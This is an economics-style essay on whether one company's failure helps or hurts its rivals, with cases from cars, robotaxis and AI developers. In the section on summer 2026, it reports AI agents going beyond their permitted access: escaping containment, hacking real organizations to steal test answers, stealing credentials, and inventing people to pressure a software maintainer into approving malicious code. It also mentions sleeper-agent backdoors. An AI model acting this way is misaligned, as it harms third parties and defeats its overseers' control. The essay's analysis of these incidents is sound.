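The Volkswagen emissions scandal was worse than an ordinary recall because the company had cheated. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of selling about 500,000 diesel cars with software that made them appear to meet emissions limits in tests, while they polluted more on the road. Volkswagen admitted it two days later. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, studied what this did to BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, the other German brands on sale in the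 United States. (Audi and Porsche belong to Volkswagen.)

They first compared these brands' sales growth with that of non-German makers, before and after the scandal. The German brands' growth fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the others. It fell by 8.4 points without diesel cars, so a general turn against diesel can't explain the drop. But this comparison gives only a net effect. Some people who would have bought a Volkswagen bought a BMW instead, which hides part of the spillover. Others bought a Ford or a Toyota, so the scandal affected the non-German makers too.

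Bachmann and colleagues needed to know where Volkswagen's lost customers would go to separate the two effects. They used a survey in which households reported the car they had bought and the other car they had "most seriously considered". If many Volkswagen buyers name a BMW as their second choice, researchers can use a model of demand to estimate how many extra cars BMW would sell if Volkswagen became less attractive. This is much the same information as a diversion ratio, and it doesn't depend on the scandal. Their model allowed the value buyers placed on Volkswagens, other German cars and diesels to change after the scandal. They estimated that a Volkswagen had become worth $3,057 less to the average buyer, and another German car $2,057 less.

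The last step was a simulation. The researchers took the market as it was in 2014, the year before the scandal, and switched the changes in buyers' tastes on and off while holding prices fixed. These are the results for the other German makers:

| Effect | Change in annual US sales | As a share of 2014 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | −244,607 cars | −34.6% |
| Switching from Volkswagen | +77,342 cars | +11.0% |
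| Change in taste for diesel | +1,300 cars | +0.2% |
| Net effect | −165,965 cars | −23.5% |

So the 34.6% measures only the spillover, and customers switching from Volkswagen offset about a third of it. Makers from other countries gained less than 1% from these customers. The makers of the closest substitutes for Volkswagen's cars lost the most, even though they were best placed to benefit from its disgrace.

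It is fairly safe to conclude that the other German makers lost more than they gained, but the size of the loss is much less certain. The estimate behind the 34.6% falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It also rests on a single year of sales after the scandal, 2016, so anything else that hurt German car sales that year would count as spillover. The net loss of 23.5% is also much larger than the 9.2-point fall in the simpler comparison.

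Buyers apparently had no reason to suspect BMW and Mercedes-Benz. The university tests that led to Volkswagen's exposure had included a BMW, which passed. After the scandal, Google searches for Volkswagen jumped, while searches for BMW and Mercedes stayed at their normal level. Negative Twitter posts about Volkswagen also rose sharply. Positive posts about the other German makers became less common, but negative ones did not increase. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that buyers did not think the other companies had cheated. The scandal had damaged the reputation of "German engineering", which all of them had used to sell their cars.

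A Japanese recall helped other Japanese carmakers, while a German scandal hurt other German ones. This is probably partly because Volkswagen's offense was bigger and more deliberate than the faults behind most recalls. Price may also be part of the reason. Giannetti and Srinivasan found that the benefit from another company's recall was smaller for expensive cars, presumably because people who pay extra for a reputation care more when it is damaged. BMW and Mercedes-Benz sell many expensive cars.

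### Cruise and Waymo

In the summer of 2023, Cruise, owned by GM, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, were running robotaxis (driverless taxis) in San Francisco. On August 10, California allowed both to expand. Cruise had permission for about 300 cars and Waymo was using about 100, according to WPR's *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year* (2023). Both companies faced some opposition. The police and fire departments had counted nearly 75 cases in which driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews, and protesters had found they could stop a car from moving by putting a traffic cone on its hood.

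A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Cruise to halve its fleet but gave no such order to Waymo.

On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over, as robotaxis generally do in situations they can't handle, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with critical injuries.

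Cruise gave some news outlets a video that ended just after the car hit her. The DMV said that Cruise had at first withheld the footage of the dragging from the agency too, and handed it over ten days later. Cruise said that it had provided the whole video from the start. At the end of October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise then took its nearly 1,000 cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive had resigned by mid-November, and the company later announced that it would lay off almost a quarter of its staff.

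Many observers expected Waymo to suffer too. Insurance Thought Leadership's *A Moment of Truth for AVs* warned that the investigation could extend to Waymo and other companies. It cited the investor Reilly Brennan's view that makers of self-driving cars "Win Alone but Lose Together", meaning that Waymo gets credit only for its own successes but is hurt by any company's failure. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave WPR a more specific reason. He said the whole industry had promoted the same talking points as Cruise, above all that its cars were safer than human drivers. If one company loses its credibility, people have less reason to believe the same claim from the others.

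Waymo tried to set itself apart by pointing to its caution. In March 2024 it started offering driverless rides in Los Angeles, first to employees and then to selected members of the public. Axios' *Robotaxi hopefuls work to overcome their rivals' sins* (2024) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, answered critics who found the company too slow by saying "we took a lot of heat for obeying traffic laws". In KQED's *After Cruise's Implosion, What's Next for Robotaxis?* (2024), the reporter Joshua Bote said that even before the accident people had seen Cruise and Waymo as something like the hare and the tortoise. He called Waymo the new "top dog" but thought that Cruise's mishaps had hurt the whole market and that Waymo now had to work harder to win trust.

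The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also opened an investigation into Waymo in May 2024, but it concerned 22 incidents with Waymo's own cars. Cruise never recovered, and GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. Waymo was carrying tens of thousands of people a week in March 2024. It passed 250,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2025, and in February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000.

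Waymo's growth after the accident is some evidence against the view that any company's failure hurts Waymo. If the harm had been large, Waymo should have had trouble opening in new cities, but it opened in Los Angeles less than six months after the accident. This doesn't refute the view, because Waymo might have grown even faster without the accident. It also had so few cars that it may have lost thousands of potential riders and still filled every seat. Such a loss would appear in surveys long before it reduced the number of rides.

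Riders who switched from Cruise don't explain much of Waymo's growth either. Cruise had only a few hundred cars in San Francisco, and its riders could easily go back to Uber and Lyft, which most people were still using, according to Bote. Waymo gained more when its closest competitor disappeared. That took more than a year, so a study of share prices in the days after October 2 would have missed most of the gain.

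Weaker competitors may have been at greater risk than Waymo. By March 2024, Motional was looking for money because one of its two owners had decided to stop funding it, and Phantom Auto, which made technology for driving cars remotely, was closing. Axios doesn't show that Cruise's accident caused either problem, and self-driving companies had been failing before the accident. Still, investors with doubts about the industry would probably drop the weakest companies first.

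It also helped Waymo that public alarm tends to pass. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the history of self-driving incidents as a series of crises and recoveries, and notes that bursts of media attention after a death are short. The pattern is rough, because the data cover 75 incidents over more than ten years, with none in most months. The data also track incidents and news reports but not ridership.

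### Do the same conditions matter for AI developers?

Severity is the condition with the clearest evidence. Ho and colleagues' results support it, and so does *Understanding reputational disaster during economic crises* (2025), which examined 6,288 events that damaged airlines' reputations. It found that severe and novel events hurt share prices, and that the harm spread within the industry. The tendency probably carries over to AI developers, but a threshold of ten deaths does not, because an AI model can leak a bank's customer records or wreck its software without injuring anybody. The Volkswagen scandal didn't involve a crash either.

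Novelty is a reason to expect more spillover in AI than in aviation. A business that has just given an AI agent access to its accounts can't reassure itself with decades of safe use, as a nervous airline passenger can. The airline data also don't include accidents as severe as those that worry AI developers most, since the worst crash in Akyildirim and colleagues' sample killed 312 people.

Similarity between competitors matters in two ways. They can share an actual fault, like the accelerator pedal in the Toyotas and some of GM's cars, or only a reputation, as BMW and Volkswagen do. Both apply to AI developers, whose models make many of the same mistakes, as Tieman and Markou found, and who describe their products in much the same terms. If several developers tell customers that careful testing makes their models safe, a failure at one that had tested carefully gives people reason to doubt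 all of them. A developer that claims to test more carefully than the others is better protected from this doubt, as long as customers believe the claim.

But similar products are also the easiest to switch between. The buyers Giannetti and Srinivasan studied turned to other Japanese cars for this reason, and Volkswagen's customers disproportionately turned to other German ones. So we can't tell from similarity alone whether a competitor will gain or lose. Similarity raises both quantities in the net-effect formula, and the balance may well depend on what failed. Customers have good reason to move to the most similar alternative if a developer's billing system breaks, but little reason to if its model deceives them in a way that they think any such model might.

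Customer overlap in aviation has a close parallel among businesses that buy AI. Many already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, like passengers at an airport where two airlines fly to the same city. Unlike a traveler who must get from New York to London and has almost no alternative to flying, many businesses could go back to doing a task the way they did it two years ago, just as Cruise's riders could call an Uber. That makes it easier for them to leave AI altogether, which increases spillover to rival developers.

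The relative size of the companies also matters. Small airlines lost passengers when a large one crashed, and complaints about cars spread more easily from a dominant brand to a weaker one. These findings are a reason not to rely on the simple two-firm model, in which competitors are most likely to profit from an accident at a large developer. People may judge a whole technology by its best-known brand, and for many, AI means ChatGPT. An accident involving ChatGPT could offer Claude more new customers than an accident involving any other AI, but it could also do more to put people off Claude.

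Concealment has the weakest evidence of these conditions, because none of these studies compared accidents that a company hid with similar ones it admitted. Volkswagen and Cruise were both accused of hiding something, but their competitors fared very differently. The other German carmakers lost sales even though they had not taken part in Volkswagen's deception. Waymo kept its permits, and Cruise's alleged dishonesty gave the DMV a reason to act that applied only to Cruise.

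The difference may be due to who was judging the companies. California's regulators issued permits to each company separately and required every company testing driverless cars to report its collisions, so they had some basis for treating Waymo differently. Car buyers had no such process, and judging by the search data, few of them tried to find out whether BMW had cheated. If an AI developer is caught in a cover-up, a large bank that uses its products can send questions to a competitor, and may switch if it likes the answers. A household that pays $20 a month for a chatbot probably won't ask, and is more likely to react as the car buyers did.

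## What have failures at AI developers done to their competitors?

The best test so far came in 2026. Between July 21 and August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organizations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed first, so for a few days Anthropic looked like a careful competitor that might benefit from a rival's failure, until Anthropic announced three incidents of its own.

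### Two weeks in the summer of 2026

In May, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to contact each other and reach the internet. One of the company's teams noticed some of this late in the month, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize what it meant. A few days later, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a hacking test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

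Hugging Face caught the intruders and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. By July 24, AI executives were publicly pressing OpenAI for more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

On July 23, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing its records of past ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest from April, Claude got into the real systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, Claude took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic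 and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. Anthropic published its findings on July 30.

While Anthropic was preparing that announcement, one of its models misbehaved during a test in London. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, with internet access allowed and some of the developers' safeguards turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

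AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures certainly don't show that the safety-branded developer's model was safer, but they are too weak to rank the two developers because the runs weren't independent of each other. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

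Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, was still on hold. A pause at one developer would normally give its rivals a chance to get ahead, but Anthropic, one of the rivals best placed to do so, had paused some of its own training too.

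More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves endorsed the letter within hours. Regulators later questioned both companies, including in a US consumer-protection inquiry.

### What the two companies said about each other

OpenAI's disclosure did prompt Anthropic's review. Anthropic said so itself, and it encouraged other developers to make the same check. It commended OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed four ways in which its own incidents were different:

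- It had found them in a "proactive review", before the affected organizations noticed anything.
- Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown security flaw to get out.
- The failure was closer to an operational one than to a failure of alignment, meaning the effort to make a model behave as its developer intends.
- Its most recent model had stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

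Some of these differences reflect less well on Anthropic than they seem to. It missed the first incident for about three months, until a competitor's accident prompted it to look. Claude didn't break out of anything, because the connection was open, but nobody had checked whether it was closed.

The claim about alignment is the weakest. In all four runs of the most serious incident, the model eventually recognized that the company it was attacking was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Nolan reported that by September Anthropic was describing "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5 and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI had brought in, similarly described OpenAI's agents as chasing a score. The model that did stop had already scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application. Anthropic cautioned that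 it would need more tests before concluding that newer models behave better.

OpenAI (2026) did not mention Anthropic when it announced the breach or in its updates through July 29. A month later it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It predicted that many other developers' models would soon have similar abilities, and said the risks "extend beyond OpenAI" and needed the whole industry's attention.

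Each company described the events in the way that suited it. OpenAI had failed first, and its customers would have less reason to leave if they saw the failure as a problem all AI developers shared. Anthropic benefited if people saw a difference between the two companies. OpenAI's description was self-serving, but the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta had shown that it was largely correct.

Anthropic got a little credit for the differences it had listed. Semafor's *Anthropic says Claude AI model hacked three companies* called Anthropic's breach "less dramatic" than OpenAI's but concluded that both pointed to a difficult future. After AISI's disclosure, Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) criticized the lax safeguards around agent testing in general, and its headline named both companies, which would have given a casual reader no reason to prefer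 one to the other.

### Did customers, revenue or investors move?

Business customers mostly stayed where they were. Ramp tracks the share of US businesses on its platform that pay each developer. The July and August figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and the June figures follow from the changes given there:

| Month in 2026 | Paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI |
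|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

In August, the first full month after the disclosures, neither developer's share fell, and businesses did not rush from OpenAI to Anthropic. Both developers did grow more slowly than in July. If they would have kept July's pace without the incidents, then the incidents left Anthropic's share about 0.8 percentage points lower, equal to just under 2% of its business customers, and OpenAI's about 0.1 points lower. That attributes a lot to the incidents, because growth in business use of AI was slowing anyway. But the count also misses businesses that kept their subscriptions and used them less.

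In August, median monthly AI spending per employee fell 9.7%, from $7,976 to $7,205, among the 1% of businesses that spend the most per employee. This could be spillover, but Ramp offers more ordinary explanations. Many engineers take August off, both developers had cut prices, and some businesses were steering their staff toward cheaper models. The estimate is also volatile because it is based on a small group of firms. Kharazian reported that total AI spending reached a new peak in October, so any drop in demand was either brief or too small to outweigh the growth.

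OpenAI's revenue rose quickly in the quarter when the breach became public. Its annualized revenue reached more than $40 billion, up 35% since the start of the quarter, according to Financial Times figures that Willison quoted in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The newspaper attributed the growth to the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, although an unreleased research model did most of the damage. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, but nearly all of that growth came before its own disclosure, so it doesn't show how customers responded.

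Businesses seem to have paid more attention to the models' quality than to their behavior in testing. According to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Sizov, 2026), Kharazian attributed OpenAI's growth to the quality of GPT-5.6 Sol and thought that Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable new model, had disappointed buyers because of its price and data-retention rules. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens (units of text) that businesses bought from Anthropic, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of those they bought from OpenAI.

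The breach may even have advertised OpenAI's models. OpenAI's first announcement described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. A company that wants an AI to find holes in its defenses could reasonably be impressed by one that had found holes in Hugging Face's. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new tools, but that is hard to believe, given that OpenAI exposed its own secrets and delayed its largest training run.

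It also matters that customers weren't the victims. OpenAI said the breach had not affected customer data or the working of its products, and Anthropic said its tests ran on systems with no access to customer data. Both ran the tests without the safeguards in their ordinary products. OpenAI later found that the normal ChatGPT setup could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same hacking test more than a hundredfold. A purchasing manager who reads this has some reason to worry about the developers' competence, but much less than if a model had deleted the company's files. In airline terms, these incidents were closer to a crash with few deaths than to a disaster, and we can't use them to predict the effects of an accident that hurt customers directly.

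Investors' reactions are harder to observe because neither company had publicly traded shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that both companies were preparing listings at expected values of more than $1 trillion each, and that these could be under threat. Two weeks later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, reported that Anthropic planned to list in October at $2 trillion. Anthropic filed that month and included its warning about accidents at other developers among the risks. The disclosures evidently didn't stop the plan, but a reported target doesn't show what investors would actually pay. We would need prices from before and after July 30 to see whether they had become more cautious.

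### Why a shared fault leaves a competitor little to gain

The summer's figures don't include a clear case of switching, because OpenAI's closest competitor had also failed. We would expect both to fail in a common-cause failure, a fault that several developers have because they use similar technology and methods.

In the example with firms A and B, 8 of the 10 customers who leave B after its accident still want AI, and 4 of those go to A because they think it is safer. If every developer turns out to have the same fault, the 8 have no safer developer to switch to, so they may as well stay with B, while the 2 who have given up on AI still leave. A loses 1.5 customers to spillover, as before, but no longer gains 4 from B, so its net result changes from a gain of 2.5 customers to a loss of 1.5.

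A good reputation won't restore the gain, because it works by persuading people that the firm is different. It could make the loss worse, because customers who chose A mainly for its safety have more reason to feel let down than those who chose B for its price. The firm that profits is one that can show it doesn't have the fault. If A and B both have it and a third developer doesn't, the third can win customers from both.

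The summer's trouble may partly have had a common cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI had all turned off safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI called its choices common practice in frontier AI testing. None of the three had monitoring that caught the agents in time. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also both pointed to reinforcement learning as a source of the problem. A model trained this way may learn to earn its reward in ways its developer never intended, such as stealing the answers.

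The agents' routes to the internet had less in common. Anthropic and its evaluator had misunderstood each other about a connection, OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. A developer could have avoided all three problems. But once the agents were online, they did similar things in all three places, apparently for similar reasons. So the failures shared causes in the models' behavior and the way people tested them, though not in the details of the containment.

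Lawyers advising businesses that use AI were more cautious. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* argued that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry-wide pattern, but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Later disclosures by AISI and Meta strengthened the case for a pattern.

Anthropic found its six bad runs, about one in 23,500, only because it went looking. A developer that has announced nothing may have tested its models more safely, or it may never have checked. This makes it harder for a competitor to gain from a clean record, because a well-informed buyer should give it little credit for silence. A less informed buyer might give it a lot, in which case a developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds loses customers to one that doesn't search.

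OpenAI's accident helped Anthropic in a way that customer counts don't measure. Anthropic learned from it that its own tests might not be contained, and within two days it had stopped them and found all three incidents. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Claude might have broken into more companies. The warning didn't reach everyone in time, as Mythos 5's unauthorized actions at AISI began on July 25, two days after Anthropic halted its tests.

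### A failure peculiar to one developer

In the weeks around New Year 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. Many of these images appeared on the social network X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several other countries opened investigations.

This failure came more from xAI's choices than from technology that all developers share. Most image generators can produce such pictures unless something prevents it, but xAI had deliberately given Grok looser limits on sexual content than its main rivals gave their products. Customers disgusted by the images could therefore find a stricter alternative. Spillover should also have been weaker. New rules would do a careful competitor little harm, because a ban on sexualized images of real people would require almost no change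 from a company that already blocks them. By contrast, the new controls on testing after the summer's breaches took up time and computing power at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

On this reasoning, xAI's rivals should have gained, but they had few business customers to win from it. Only about 3% of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying xAI in June 2026. Even if all of them had moved to Anthropic, and none had already been paying it, Anthropic's share would have risen by only about 3 percentage points. Instead, Ramp reported that xAI had its fastest growth in a year in July, reaching 4%. xAI could have lost customers in January and won them back by then, but the scandal didn't do lasting damage to its business sales.

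January 2026 was also a very good month for Anthropic, but its growth isn't evidence of customers switching from xAI after the scandal. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian) reports that the share of businesses paying both OpenAI and Anthropic had doubled in a year, from 8% to 16%. This suggests that many businesses were adding a second supplier, which they might have done whatever Grok was producing.

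At least one very large customer was not put off by the scandal. While it was going on, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. The failure hurt the people in the images, most of whom were not xAI's paying customers, so a buyer who cared only about its own work had no reason to leave.

Most Grok users are consumers, who often use it through X, and Ramp's data don't cover them. A fair test would measure how many people who used Grok in December had moved to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude by February, and compare that with the same months a year earlier. It would also have to account for a boycott of ChatGPT early in the year, which led some people to look for a new chatbot for reasons unrelated to Grok.

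### Do share prices reflect AI risk?

Share prices can also indicate whether AI risks are shared, since a danger that threatens many companies should move many share prices together. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) examined this using ten years of news. Investors can protect themselves from trouble at one company by owning shares in hundreds of others. They can't do that with a danger that affects most companies at once, so they demand a higher return for holding the shares most exposed to it. A risk that earns such a return is called "priced" and is probably common to many companies.

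Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk, and used a statistical method to sort them into 18 topics based on which words tend to appear together. Shen kept 14 of these topics and matched them to the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of possible harms from AI. The topics fell into only four categories: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. For each of the four, Shen measured how much news appeared each day and how much of it was unexpected given the recent past.

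Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with the unexpected news, sorted the companies into five groups by that sensitivity every month, and compared the following month's returns of the most and least sensitive groups. Of the four risks, only misinformation made a consistent difference. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, the most sensitive shares earned 0.49 to 0.57% more a month than the least sensitive, or roughly 6 to 7% a year. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.43% a month and not statistically significant. A second method, which estimated the return for all four risks together, found a significant effect for misinformation in all 30 versions of the test and none for the other three risks.

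The name "misinformation" is misleading, because the category's news came from a single topic about elections, government policy and the regulation of AI. This news peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and US executive orders on AI, so Shen interprets a rise in it as a sign that the rules are becoming clearer. The sensitive shares do well when that happens and badly when policy is uncertain, and investors want higher returns for bearing that uncertainty. The effect also appears before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the newspaper wrote far less about AI risk. This makes it less likely that a recent burst of attention explains the result, but the measure may still partly capture political news in general.

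If Shen's interpretation is right, regulation is the kind of AI risk that investors treat as common to many companies. That is consistent with one of the ways developers share a fate, but it doesn't show that accidents lead to regulation, or that regulation hurts AI developers more than other companies.

Shen did not test whether one developer's technical failure harms the others, because none of the 14 topics matched the repository's category for system failures closely enough to give it any weight. Shen predicted that such failures would mostly stay confined to particular systems and their users at this stage of AI's adoption. The events of summer 2026 count somewhat against that prediction, although the study's data ended seven months earlier.

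The sample also consists of listed US companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private during those ten years. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were listed, but they earn most of their money from advertising, shopping, software and cloud computing, so a change in the outlook for their AI models may barely affect their share prices. An event study like those of plane crashes would need a frontier developer that was publicly traded and mainly an AI business on the day a rival announced an accident.

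## Do business customers pay for a safer developer?

Businesses mostly kept their AI suppliers after the break-ins of summer 2026. They may not have cared much, or they may have seen no safer supplier to move to. How they choose suppliers in ordinary times gives some idea of which explanation is right. Anthropic has told them for years that a safer developer will save them money.

### The sales argument

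*Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an undated Anthropic sales brochure from when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was current, states the argument most plainly. Anthropic promises businesses "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". All of these problems would hurt the customer, as when an airline gets bad press because its chatbot insulted passengers.

Anthropic also uses its research on larger dangers as a reason to buy. It had shown that a model can behave normally until a certain phrase triggers hidden instructions, and it warns that such a "sleeper agent" could cause data breaches or sabotage in a business. The warning is reasonable, since a model that deceives the people running it is a problem for businesses too. But the brochure doesn't estimate how many crises or how much downtime a customer would avoid. Its main evidence against competitors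 is outside research, including a public leaderboard, suggesting that Claude was harder to jailbreak (persuade to ignore its restrictions) than their models.

Even the customers Anthropic chose to quote had reasons besides safety for buying. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, praised Claude for avoiding unsafe and deceptive behavior and for writing accurate code. The banking software company nCino had asked providers about trust and security early on and thought Anthropic was ahead, but it was just as excited about the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DoorDash, the food delivery company, used Claude through Amazon's cloud to build a customer service system in eight weeks. It credited Claude's ability to limit made-up answers and detect abuse, and said this had helped halve development time.

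Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the same case in interviews. He told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were businesses that cared a lot about the model not behaving unpredictably or making facts up. In June 2024, CIO Dive reported his view that safety and security were not "in conflict with having the best model". He told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, "Businesses value trust and reliability".

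Amodei also told Kahn that selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives, because companies that depend on consumers' attention are tempted to make their products addictive. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said customers want to know whether the model does what they asked. So the safety Anthropic sells to businesses is mostly reliability.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft offer businesses much the same protections, so a purchasing manager comparing those protections would find little to choose between the companies. All four hold outside security certifications, and by default they don't train their models on business customers' data. In the last four months of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and finally Anthropic each promised to defend paying business customers sued for copyright infringement over an AI's output. This promise, called an indemnity,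 is valuable, but it doesn't cover a customer's losses if a model deletes the customer's database.

Customers can rely on a cloud provider for security instead of the developer. Amodei pointed out in 2024 that a company using Claude through Amazon's cloud didn't have to rely on the security of a three-and-a-half-year-old startup. He acknowledged the concern about a startup's security, saying that in the customer's place, "I would ask the same question". Amazon presumably provides equally good security for the other developers' models it hosts.

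### How much of the business does Anthropic have?

If the sales argument works, the safety-branded developer should be doing well with businesses, and it is. How well depends on who is counting.

Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic gets 55% of business spending on model APIs, which let companies build models into their own software. That was up from 40% a year earlier. Menlo put OpenAI's share at 31%, up from 27%, and Google's at 9%, down from 21%. Its report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers by the polling company Morning Consult, according to the Chinese news article *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

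A survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI ahead. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) asked 100 executives at very large companies which models they used and how much they spent. OpenAI received about 56% of the spending. Of these companies, 78% used OpenAI's models in real work, not just in tests, and 44% used Anthropic's.

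Ramp's payment data fall between the two, and Ramp has less obvious reason to favor either developer. Its sample covers more than 85,000 US businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

| Source | What it counts | Interest | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Share of business spending through APIs | Investor in Anthropic | 55% | 31% |
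| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Share of very large companies using the models in production | Investor in OpenAI | 44% | 78% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Share of businesses on Ramp that pay the developer | Card provider | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Differences in method could explain why each investor's survey favors the company it backs, even if nobody manipulated the numbers. Menlo's figure for APIs leaves out subscriptions such as ChatGPT's business plans, where OpenAI is strong. Wang and colleagues left out startups that make AI coding tools, some of which are big customers of Anthropic. They also ran their survey months earlier, when Anthropic was smaller, and they note that their respondents were not a random sample.

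Menlo's survey can be checked against figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors in the summer of 2025. Kahn reported that Anthropic's API revenue was $3.1 billion and OpenAI's $2.9 billion, a lead of about 7%. Menlo's survey at the time showed a much bigger lead, with Anthropic at about a third of the business market and OpenAI at 25%. OpenAI disputed Menlo's numbers. Menlo seems to have had the order right for APIs, but its estimate of the gap seems less reliable.

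### Why do companies choose one model over another?

On its face, a 2024 Menlo survey strongly supports Anthropic's argument. Companies that had moved to a new language model cited "security and safety considerations" (quoted in Willison, 2024) most often as a reason, at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and expanded capabilities at 41%.

These numbers are too close together for their order to mean much. They add up to far more than 100%, so companies could give several reasons, and we can't tell which one decided the matter. The category also combines safety with security. A manager who chose it may have been thinking about who can read the company's files, which has little to do with whether the developer is careful about bioweapons. People who choose suppliers for a living also have some reason to give the answer that sounds responsible. The same passage gives a different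 reason for Anthropic's growth that year. Its share of the business market doubled from 12% to 24% as some companies switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available.

By 2026, Menlo itself described the market as one where, for now, "money follows capability". Respondents to Wang and colleagues' survey also attributed Anthropic's gains to rapid improvement in its models since late 2024. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers in that survey were already using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its newest models at the time. Two investors with opposite interests thus credit capability rather than safety, and neither has much reason to play safety down, least of all Menlo.

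The tasks for which companies choose Claude also suggest that they choose it for its capability. Most large companies use several developers' models and choose among them by task. Anthropic leads in software development and data analysis, while OpenAI leads in general chatbots and customer support, according to Wang and colleagues. If fear of a public-relations crisis were driving sales, we would expect Anthropic, the safety-branded developer, to do best in customer support, where the model talks to the public. A coding mistake can be expensive too, but another programmer may well catch it before any customer sees it. The actual pattern is close to the opposite of that expectation, though this isn't a clean test, because OpenAI has an advantage in customer support from companies adopting its models for that early on.

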